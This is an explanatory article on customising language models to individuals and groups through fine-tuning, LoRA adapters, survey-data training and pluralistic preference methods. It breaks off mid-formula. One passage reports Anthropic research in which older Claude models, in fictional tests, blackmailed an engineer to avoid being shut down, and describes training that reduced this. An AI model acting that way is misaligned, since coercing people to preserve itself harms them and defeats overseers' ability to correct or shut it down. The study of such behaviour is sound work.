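# Customising language models to individuals and groups through fine-tuning, adapters and mixture-of-experts

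## What does it mean to customise a language model, and where can the change be made?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. A developer usually trains one model and serves it to everyone. Customising, or personalising, such a model means tailoring its output to the preferences, needs and characteristics of one person or a group. This is close to the definition in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024). For example, a nurse may want drug information without the explanations meant for patients, and a law firm may want its letters in the house style.

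Users can get some customisation by asking for it in each request. The alternative is to change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Zhang and colleagues point out that further training is personalisation only when it serves what particular people want, and that training a model to do a task better for everyone is ordinary engineering.

### How one model comes to serve everyone

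The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Most of this happens in pretraining, where the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it.

Few developers publish the details of how they train their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives them for a model with 375 billion weights. The team pretrained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a checker scores the outcome, and a last round of training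 on demonstrations. Many chat models also go through preference training, which uses judgements of which of two answers is better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these later stages, describes pretraining as supplying knowledge, training on demonstrations as supplying form, and preference training as supplying taste.

The base model is the shared model, already trained for general use, from which every customised version starts. Some writers use the term only for a model that has been pretrained but not trained further.

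Pretraining text and preference judgements are both pooled across many people. Pretraining mixes the writing of millions of people, and the model scores best by giving each continuation the probability it has in that mixture. A pretrained model can therefore continue a text in many voices. Preference training narrows that range. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of judges like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. Training on their pooled verdicts produces a model that is direct with everyone, which serves the 40% less well. Pooling does no harm where people agree, and *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some preferences, such as liking a friendly and helpful tone, are close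 to universal. Pooling causes problems where people disagree, because the usual method treats their disagreement as noise.

There is some evidence for the narrowing. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave several models multiple-choice survey questions before and after this later training and compared the spread of answers with that of human respondents. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when the two spreads are identical. After the training, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the distance fell, but it was unclear whether the two versions compared were really from before and after the training. These models are old, and the study presented the result as preliminary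 evidence. The result fits the mechanism, since a model that puts most of its probability on one option will match a divided public badly.

After training, a language model's weights stay fixed, so the same prompt yields the same probabilities no matter who typed it. Anything specific to a person has to come from outside those weights.

### The places where a user or group can enter

Xie and colleagues define customisation using a score, r(x, y, u), for how well answer y to request x satisfies user u. The aim is to find, for each user, a way of answering that maximises the expected value of r. Ordinary preference training solves the same problem without u, so the practical question is where to reintroduce it.

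The prompt is the easiest place to customise a model. A system can add a short profile to each request ("a nurse; prefers brief answers"), or it can search the user's history for items relevant to the request and add those, which is called retrieval. The model's weights don't change, the customisation takes effect at once, and deleting the text undoes it. However, the model must process the extra text on every request, and a long history may not fit in the prompt.

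A developer can also customise a model through its training data, by collecting texts, answers or judgements that represent a user or group and training the base model further on them. This produces a separate version of the model. Training an adapter, a small set of added weights, requires fewer resources because the base model stays frozen, so one person can have their own adapter. The last place to make the change is the choice of experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and information about the user could influence which ones it picks.

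Some methods change neither the prompt nor the weights. Xie and colleagues describe several that shift the probabilities of individual tokens while the model is writing, for instance with a second model that scores partial answers. A developer can also combine changes to the weights and the prompt, for example by training one shared model to respond well to user descriptions and then supplying the descriptions in the prompt. This avoids storing weights for each person, but it requires a description of each user, which people seldom write.

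### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its supervised form the dataset consists of pairs, a prompt x and a desired answer y, and training lowers this loss:

L(W) = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ ; W)

The sum runs over every token yₜ of every answer in the dataset. P is the probability that the model with weights W assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. If the model assigns the desired token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds about 0.69. Training repeatedly computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

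The training loss has no term for who wrote the answers, so all the customising comes from the choice of data. Training on prompt-answer pairs from a thousand people gives a model of their mixture, while the same training on one person's pairs makes the model lean towards that person.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each customised version is as large as the base model. Keeping separate versions is practical for a handful of groups but not for a million users.

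### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the commonest adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it at Microsoft, on the hypothesis that the change a model needs in fine-tuning is much simpler than the model itself. Take one weight matrix W, a grid of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r lets a developer change the rank without retuning everything else. A is applied first and computes r features of the input. B then multiplies each feature by a fixed pattern and adds the results to the output. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the customised model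 begins as an exact copy of the base model.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues adapted only two matrices per layer, the "query" and "value" matrices of the attention mechanism, which the model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 64 matrices and 4.19 million trained numbers. At two bytes each, these take up about 8 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a full copy of a seven-billion-weight model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, a hundred customised versions would need 354 gigabytes, including one shared copy of the original model, compared with 35,000 gigabytes for a hundred full copies.

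To serve the result, the operator can add BA into W once and run the model at its normal speed, but that copy then serves only one customer at a time. Alternatively, the operator can keep the adapters separate and apply the right one to each request. In 2021 this was awkward to do for many customers at once. Current serving software holds many adapters in memory and handles requests for different ones in the same batch, which makes an adapter per person conceivable as a product.

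### When LoRA is as good as full fine-tuning

For some years it was unclear how much quality LoRA lost compared with full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines (2025) varied the rank from 1 to 512 and compared the loss with that of full fine-tuning. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and needed no more data. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at very low ranks.

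LoRA fell short in three situations. It trained less efficiently when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. In some settings it also suffered more from large batches (many examples processed before each adjustment), and a higher rank did not help. Finally, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on all the matrices, even with the same number of trained weights. The 4.19 million weights counted above are in an adapter of this weaker, attention-only kind. However, a single user's history of a few hundred short texts is unlikely to exceed an adapter's storage capacity.

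*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on four datasets from Baseten customers, using nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Full fine-tuning equalled or beat LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. These LoRA adapters were rank 64 and applied to every matrix, so they trained between 3.1% and 12.6% as many weights as the model has. A rank-8 adapter of the kind counted above trains well under 0.1%.

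Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that LoRA can fall well short of full fine-tuning. They trained models to follow branching procedures, such as booking a trip or settling an insurance claim, and had another model grade 200 simulated conversations per condition from 1 to 5. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for task success, while LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54, with the highest rank doing worst. On insurance claims, the most complicated procedure, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA 2.10 or less. The gap was modest on technical support for Zoom. The LoRA models nearly always finished the conversation, but they took the wrong path through the procedure.

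LoRA had the lower loss on unseen conversations, 0.81 against 0.89. This is awkward for the more favourable results, because Schulman measured loss, and so did O'Neill and colleagues in their 72 comparisons. A low loss shows that a model has picked up how the answers read, but whether it acts as intended needs its own test. Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, which leaves some doubt, although they argue that training had already converged.

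*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual examples in sentence-classification tasks. The loss fell on all kinds of example under full fine-tuning, but under LoRA it rose on those where human annotators had disagreed, apparently because a small adapter uses its capacity on the patterns most people share. If that carries over to opinions, a low-rank adapter for a group would represent the group's consensus better than the views of members who dissent. The main contrast comes from small, older models, so this is only a reason to check whether it does.

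For style and simple preferences, then, LoRA looks like a fair substitute for full fine-tuning. For complicated conduct it is risky to assume so.

### One person or a group

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between customising a model to a single user, to a persona (a type of user) and to the general public. A finer level allows a closer fit but provides less data to learn from. Xie and colleagues regard this lack of data as the usual obstacle, because most people interact with a system too little for it to learn much about them. Pooling data from similar people gets around this problem.

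A group may be a nation, a profession or a cluster of users with similar ratings. It may also be temporary, like the people using a therapy chatbot, who want the same manner from it but may share little else. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats organisations as groups, each with its own policy for making decisions. More data can't remove the differences between people within a group, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories invite stereotyping. Customisation is supposed to avoid averaging over different people, but a model adapted to "Japanese users" or "nurses" still does this on a smaller scale.

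### Style, knowledge and values

People differ in whether they want to change a model's style, knowledge or values. Style covers tone, length and format. Knowledge covers facts about the user or the field, as well as what the user already understands, so that the model doesn't explain the basics to an expert. Values, such as political outlook, risk tolerance and moral commitments, affect what the model recommends.

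The boundaries between these kinds of change are not sharp. Gârbacea observes that a preference for answers that admit uncertainty may look like a matter of style but express a conviction about how one ought to hold beliefs. The distinction is still useful because success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with another. A model can imitate a person's prose without reproducing their judgements. In one of the domains that *Whose Alignment?* examined, models made decisions with similar accuracy but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding, so checking only the decisions would have missed the difference. The distinction also matters because most people would object if two users got different facts, while few would object if they got the same fact in different tones. Zhang and colleagues accordingly list factual accuracy among the requirements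 of good personalisation, along with style and relevance.

Matching a person's values also seems to depend most on combining methods. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tried to make models reflect the values of individual people. Naming a person's top few values in the prompt and adding a LoRA adapter gave a closer match than any other condition. The match was poorer for people whose dominant values fell in the category "Personal Focus", so even a method that works on average can serve some users less well.

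### Three ways to reflect plural views

Customisation is one of several ways to deal with disagreement between people. Sorensen and colleagues define three, and much later work has adopted their terms. Suppose that 60% of a city's residents want cars banned from the centre and 40% do not, and somebody asks a model whether the ban is a good idea.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, here the case for the ban and the case against. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. Someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision gives a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

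A steerably pluralistic model takes a request x and an attribute a, such as a culture or a school of thought, and must give an answer that faithfully reflects a. If told to answer as a shopkeeper who depends on passing traffic, it would probably argue against the ban. Which attributes to allow is an open question.

A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer about as often as the population does. Asked many times, it would favour the ban in about 60% of its answers, as the residents do. This suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. It is odd for a single user, because the answer they get depends on chance. The model would also express common but harmful opinions as often as the population does.

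*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that personalisation is a form of steerable pluralism in which the model is steered towards the individual user's values. The other forms of pluralism need no information about who is asking. Overton pluralism is therefore a real alternative to customising, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to train a single small model to give the range of views by itself. This is less useful to someone who wants a letter in their own voice. A single model may also be unable to satisfy every definition of pluralism at once, because an answer that always covers both sides does not reproduce a 60-40 split in opinion.

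### LaMP, the usual test

Many experiments on customisation report scores on *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from the records of real users. It has seven tasks, each of which pairs an input with a user history. Three are classification tasks, which involve predicting which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a person will give a film, and how many stars (one to five) a reviewer will give a product. The other four involve writing news headlines, titles of scholarly papers, email subject lines and paraphrased tweets in the user's style. Average histories run from about 16 items for tweets to 287 for headlines. One version of the data tests on users absent from training, and the other on later items from known users. Citations and film tags use accuracy, and tags also use F1, which balances missed tags against wrong ones. The text tasks use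 ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which measure overlap with what the user wrote, in single words and in the longest shared word sequence. Higher is better on all of these metrics. Star ratings use mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. The emails come from a private collection, so recent papers such as *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) use the six public tasks. They report results on the validation data because the organisers hold back the test answers. Older papers may list "LaMP-2N", a news-categorisation task since withdrawn, beside "LaMP-2M", the film-tag task.

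## How far can curated training data move a model towards a group's values or opinions?

The most direct way to adapt a model's weights to a group is to choose different fine-tuning examples. Researchers first used a few dozen hand-written answers and have since moved to survey results and ratings from large panels. The surveys and ratings record what members of a group think, but only on the questions they were asked.

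### PALMS: writing the values down

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), then at OpenAI, tried the hand-written approach on GPT-3. The model had little training beyond pretraining, and many of its answers to sensitive questions were bad. For example, when it was asked why Muslims are terrorists, its answer accepted the premise and blamed the Quran.

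Solaiman and Dennison first chose eight topics, including health, relationships, political opinion and terrorism. For each, they wrote a position statement describing how the model should behave. On health, it should not diagnose or prescribe, and should oppose unconventional medicine as an alternative to treatment. On politics, it should stay nonpartisan except where human rights, the law or democratic processes are at stake. On human characteristics, it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective.

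They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten were on topics GPT-3 had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer answered them in 40 to 340 words each, and the researchers checked the answers against the position statements. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the model had reproduced the weaknesses of her prose. Fine-tuning took only two passes through the 80 examples. The remaining steps are to evaluate the model on new questions and improve the statements or examples where it falls short. Solaiman and Dennison did one round of this.

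They tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Since training on any well-written text might improve the answers, they also trained control models on 100 passages from sources such as books and Wikipedia. Human raters, who did not know which model had produced each answer, scored its match with the position statement from 1 to 5. The models trained on the 80 examples scored higher on average, and the largest models gained the most. For the 175-billion-weight model, the average across the eight topics rose from 2.88 to 3.92. The gain was largest on human characteristics (2.55 to 4.35) and smallest on terrorism (3.26 to 3.47).

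An automated toxicity score, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, showed the same trend. Among the largest models, the original was the most toxic, followed by the control and then the values-trained version. Good prose therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. The values-trained model lost little ability. On 12 of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge, it scored within one percentage point of the original, and its largest loss was about two points, on six-digit addition.

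It is surprising that 80 examples had this effect, especially as 34 of the 40 test questions resembled nothing in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison guess that GPT-3's pretraining text already contained similar views and that the examples made the model more likely to express them. If so, the method should work best for values that are common in the pretraining text and worst for those of cultures that rarely appear in it. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, point out that over 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, the first language of about 5% of people. They also gave texts expressing values from several countries to the original GPT-3, which changed some of those values to be closer to those dominant in the United States.

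The trained model scored better on average, but its answers could still have serious faults. One test question came from a child describing sexual abuse by a teacher. The original model told the child not to question the teacher. The trained model recognised the abuse and suggested telling the police or another adult, but it also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice. Solaiman and Dennison picked this answer because its rating was close to the model's average for the topic.

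The researchers also found new biases when they had each model complete phrases about people of different genders, religions and races 800 times and noted the most common descriptive word. For Muslims, the largest model's word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". One of the smaller trained models produced "Tomboy" for women, another produced "Intelligence" for Jewish people, and the smallest still produced "Terrorism" for Muslims. A single top word is a crude measure, and some of these changes may be due to chance, but they show that training towards a written position can have effects that the position statement doesn't mention.

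Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that the positions they wrote for PALMS reflected one cultural perspective, drawn from US law and international human rights law, and so carried the priorities of powerful institutions. The work was entirely in US English, and 74% of the raters were white. They also warned that settling on one position for a large group risks marginalising minorities within it. High ratings in PALMS show that the model followed the written positions, not that any group of people would endorse them.

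### SubPOP: training on survey answers

Surveys address that last problem, because polling organisations have already asked large samples of people what they think. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built the SubPOP dataset from US surveys. It has 3,362 multiple-choice questions and about 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with the distribution of its members' answers to one question. The 22 groups include Southerners, college graduates, Republicans, Hindus and people earning under $30,000. They used 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center for training and the other 133, from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, for testing.

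Each training prompt names a group and asks a survey question. The model gives a probability to each answer option, and training pushes these probabilities towards the shares of the group that chose each option. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. In SubPOP, p(a) is the share of the group that chose an answer and q(a) is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero when the two match, but swapping p and q changes its value. If a group splits evenly between two answers and the model gives them 99% and 1%, the divergence with the group as p is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for the second answer approaches zero. With the model as p, the divergence is 0.64 and can never exceed 0.69. A model trained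 on the swapped version could therefore assign almost no probability to an answer that half the group chose and incur only a modest penalty. Suh and colleagues used the group as p, which penalises that error more heavily.

To score the results, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes account of how far apart the answers are. For options in a natural order, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals of the two sets of probabilities:

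W = Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

P(i) is the share of the group choosing option i or an earlier one, and Q(i) is the same share in the model's prediction. Suppose that 20% of a group find something very likely, 50% somewhat likely, 20% not very likely and 10% very unlikely. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. One model predicts 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, with running totals of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so its distance is 0.3. Another predicts 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, with running totals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, so its distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Both models get the most popular answer wrong and misplace 30% of the group, but the second moves those people two steps along the scale instead of one.

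The size of the distance depends on how the answer options are numbered, so Suh and colleagues give two reference points. One is the distance for a model that gives every option the same probability. The other is a human floor, roughly the error that comes from polling a limited number of people. They found it by repeatedly resampling a group's respondents and comparing each resample with the original. The table gives average distances over the 22 groups. "Pew" stands for about 500 contentious questions from Pew surveys that were not in the training data, and "GSS" for the General Social Survey. "Best prompt" is the best of four ways of describing the group to the model without training it, one of which also included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

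| Test | Model | Equal probabilities | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Human floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Llama-2-7B | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| Pew | Llama-2-13B | 0.178 | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| Pew | Mistral-7B | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.031 |
| Pew | Llama-3-70B | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| GSS | Llama-2-7B | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.033 |
| GSS | Llama-2-13B | 0.208 | 0.194 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
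| GSS | Mistral-7B | 0.208 | 0.175 | 0.115 | 0.033 |
| GSS | Llama-3-70B | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by between 32% and 42% compared with the best prompt. Before training, a description of the group barely helped the smallest model do better than assigning every answer equal probability. The adapters were small, at rank 8 on the query and value matrices, which suggests that learning this kind of opinion data doesn't need much capacity. However, the models are old, and the largest gained the least on the Pew questions, so a current model might do better from a prompt alone.

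The fine-tuned models were about three times as far from the real answers as the human floor. More data would help only slowly, since a quarter of the training data gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B's distance to 0.07, which is still more than twice the floor.

The improvement carried over to groups that were not among the 22. For age groups, which the training prompts never named, fine-tuning closed an average of 44.7% of the gap between prompting and the human floor, compared with 46.7% for the groups in training. This test is somewhat easier than it sounds, because people over 65 also belong to groups whose answers the model had trained on, such as men, women, Southerners and Protestants. Transfer was weaker for Orthodox Christians (30%) and for people in the survey's "Other" racial category (28%).

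The fine-tuned model uses the group named in the prompt, rather than only predicting how Americans in general answer surveys. Suh and colleagues tested this by naming one group in the prompt and comparing the prediction with another group's answers. For groups defined by education, the error grew as the two groups became less alike, and the real groups' answers differ in the same way. The model showed no such pattern without fine-tuning.

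### What the model learns besides opinions

Some of the improvement in studies like this may come from making the model less certain rather than teaching it about a group. Preference training narrows a chat model's answers, so any adjustment that makes the model less certain will bring it closer to a divided public. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, measured this with a one-billion-weight chat model and the answers of the US public as a whole. Before fine-tuning, the model had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22. Adjusting its temperature, a single setting that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities, reduced this to 0.17. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on questions absent from training. Adjusting the temperature therefore achieved more than half of the improvement without teaching the model anything about particular opinions.

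This explanation applies less to SubPOP, because most of its models had only been pretrained and were less overconfident. Suh and colleagues did try one chat model, whose distance on the Pew questions fell from 0.308 to 0.109. Fine-tuning on survey data can evidently undo much of the narrowing that preference training causes, at least on multiple-choice questions.

Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. In all but one combination, the answers moved closer to the public's. Training on questions about politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, which makes sense if people's views on these subjects are correlated. However, Jo compared the results with the original overconfident model, so part of this improvement may again come from flattening the model's answers.

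Jo found that training a model on survey questions made no discernible difference to its free writing about the death penalty or universal healthcare. This is Jo's most important result for anyone who wants a model that talks like a group. Training had changed the probabilities of the letters A to D and apparently little else. The result comes from one very small model and eight test questions, but it is to be expected because the loss only involves those letters. A model that predicts a group's survey answers is useful to a pollster, but it may be no better than the base model at advising a member of the group.

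When training does change the free text a model writes, it can also bring unwanted changes. Jo trained another copy of the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people name, for instance, something people read besides books. The copy became somewhat better at matching the spread of human answers, but it also began to stop jokes before the punchline and left about one in three short stories unfinished, probably because it had learned to give very short answers. General knowledge improved after the game-show training but fell after the survey training. PALMS had less effect on ability, perhaps because its examples were full answers to varied questions.

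### Smaller communities

Surveys cover large demographic categories, but many groups that might want their own model are closer to a club or a profession. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) is a test built from 6,919 Reddit communities, using votes on comments as a sign of what each community prefers. Each of 17 existing models received a community profile, a post and, on average, four possible replies. The best model picked the community's preferred reply 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. When asked to predict how the community's support was divided among the replies, the best model identified the favourite only 35% of the time, and its ranking was only weakly related to the real one.

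The same models were much better at recognising a community. GPT-4o matched posts and votes to the right community 84% of the time. It kept 92% of that accuracy without seeing the votes, so it was mainly recognising the subject matter. A model may recognise that a discussion comes from a gardening forum without being able to predict which advice gardeners would approve of. Accuracy was lower for communities with few subscribers, which have the most to gain from a model of their own. Votes are an imperfect measure, since early or funny comments attract them too, and Lin and Wei had to estimate the vote counts from net scores.

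They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on the community data and tested it on a separate benchmark for predicting individuals' survey answers. Although the training data was pooled by community, the fine-tuned model predicted individuals' answers better than the same model did with only a description of the person in the prompt. On social inequality, however, putting past statements by demographically similar people in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning.

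### When different groups judge the answers

A group can also influence a model by rating its answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

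The researchers then used preference training to make separate versions of seven models, with equal amounts of feedback from each group in a pair. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Versions trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference between white and Black raters was similar. Training on women's ratings gave responses about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's. The models partly learned each group's standards, but only for the quality that the group had rated.

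These results do not show that some groups' feedback makes better models. The conservative and Black raters were more satisfied with the original responses, so their ratings gave less reason to change the models. The results also depend on the scorer's definition of emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but a different panel of experts might have judged the responses differently.

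The choice of group mattered less than the treatment of disagreement. People who rated the same response gave different scores about 85% of the time. Training on every individual toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 24 points compared with no training, about seven times the difference between using men's and women's feedback. Averaging the ratings of each response did nearly as well, at 23 points. Using the majority rating gave a reduction of 16 points, and keeping only the responses on which everyone agreed gave 4, partly because there were so few of them. The amount of data can't explain why majority voting did worse than averaging, since both leave one rating per response. When a minority of raters find a response offensive, majority voting discards their ratings, but an average still reflects them to some extent.

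### Does a group model turn people into a stereotype?

The main objection to group models, and a well-founded one, is that they replace a varied set of people with one typical member. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity among raters in the same demographic group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model that gave "the conservative view" of what is toxic would therefore misrepresent many conservatives.

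Whether training produces a stereotype depends largely on what the model has to predict. Suh and colleagues trained one version of Llama-2-7B on only the most popular answer in each group. Its distance from the real answers on the Pew questions was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 from prompting. The version trained on the full spread of answers reached 0.106. A model can also be good at naming a group's most popular answer and still stereotype the group. Modular Pluralism, a system that combines several community-trained models, picked the most popular answer more often than prompting did, but its distance from the real spread was 0.285, worse than if it had given every answer equal probability.

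So the objection doesn't hold for a model that predicts the spread of opinion in a large group, but it has more force for small groups. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.160 for Hindus and 0.159 for Muslims, compared with 0.097 for white respondents. Much of this difference reflects the survey, because each of the two religious groups made up less than 1% of respondents. The human floor was 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims, compared with 0.012 for white respondents. But a developer can't tell which part of the training data is noise, and will end up with a less reliable picture of the people the base model also has the least information about.

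The objection is strongest when the user is a single person. If 60% of a group favours a policy, an assistant that has to take one view will be wrong for 40% of members if it always takes the majority's, and for nearly half if it chooses at random in those proportions. Better group data can't fix this, but narrower groups might help. Lin and Wei got their best results when they described a person by all their group identities together. However, knowing how women answer and how Southerners answer doesn't tell us how Southern women answer, and Suh and colleagues left such combinations for later work.

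All of these tests use options, votes or ratings, and none checks whether a group model's free writing is a caricature, with exaggerated dialect or opinions that few members hold. The word counts in PALMS come closest, and they showed that fine-tuning introduced new stereotypes as well as removing old ones.

### Does values training carry over to new situations?

A group's examples can only cover a small part of what its members will ask. The PALMS results were encouraging about whether training carries over to other questions, but the test questions covered the same eight topics in the same format as the training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a harder test, made up of fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes acted badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar cases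 improved its test results but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. The model's own misconduct on the test fell to about zero, even though this training never put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

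The reasons given in the examples seem to matter a good deal. According to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of this work, training on answers that only showed the right conduct reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on the same answers with the ethical reasoning written out reduced it to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice conversations also worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of material imitating the test. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail on the test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. The later models differ from Opus 4 in many other ways, so the controlled comparisons are better evidence for the method.

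The more obvious training, on cases like those in the test, failed, so a group that checks its model only on questions resembling its training examples could easily miss how narrow the effect has been.

Anthropic was training for its own idea of good conduct, with far more resources than most groups have, and nearly everyone agrees that a model should avoid blackmail. The method may not work as well for a contested value, such as how much weight to give to family duty. Still, a group that wants a model to reflect its values on questions it didn't anticipate would do well to include its reasons in the training answers. Survey data doesn't contain reasons, so a developer who starts from SubPOP would have to collect them separately.

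## How can a model serve people whose preferences conflict?

Ordinary preference training averages over the judgements of different people. A developer who records who made each judgement can instead try to fit a separate standard of quality to each person.

### The Bradley-Terry model and what pooling does

Preference training often begins with a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links these scores to the judges' choices between two answers, A and B:

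P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Suppose that 60% of judges always choose short answers and 40% always choose long ones. A single reward model fits these choices best when short answers score 0.41 higher, because that gap corresponds to a 60% probability of choosing the short answer. The reward model therefore preserves the split in opinion, but training the language model towards high scores largely removes it. Developers normally add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting model. Under that penalty, the best result makes each answer's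 probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If the model began by writing short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, short answers become about 58 times as likely as long ones, so the model writes them 98% of the time.

The same gap of 0.41 would result if every judge chose short answers six times out of ten. A model that always kept its answers short would then suit everyone fairly well. The pooled scores are identical in the two cases, so a developer can't use them to determine whether people disagree or are merely undecided.

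### A reward that depends on the user

The remedy is to let the score depend on the user as well as the answer. A separate reward model for each person would need far more judgements than anyone will give, typically thousands. Most methods therefore assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few shared ingredients:

r(x, y, u) = c₁φ₁(x, y) + c₂φ₂(x, y) + … + c_Kφ_K(x, y)

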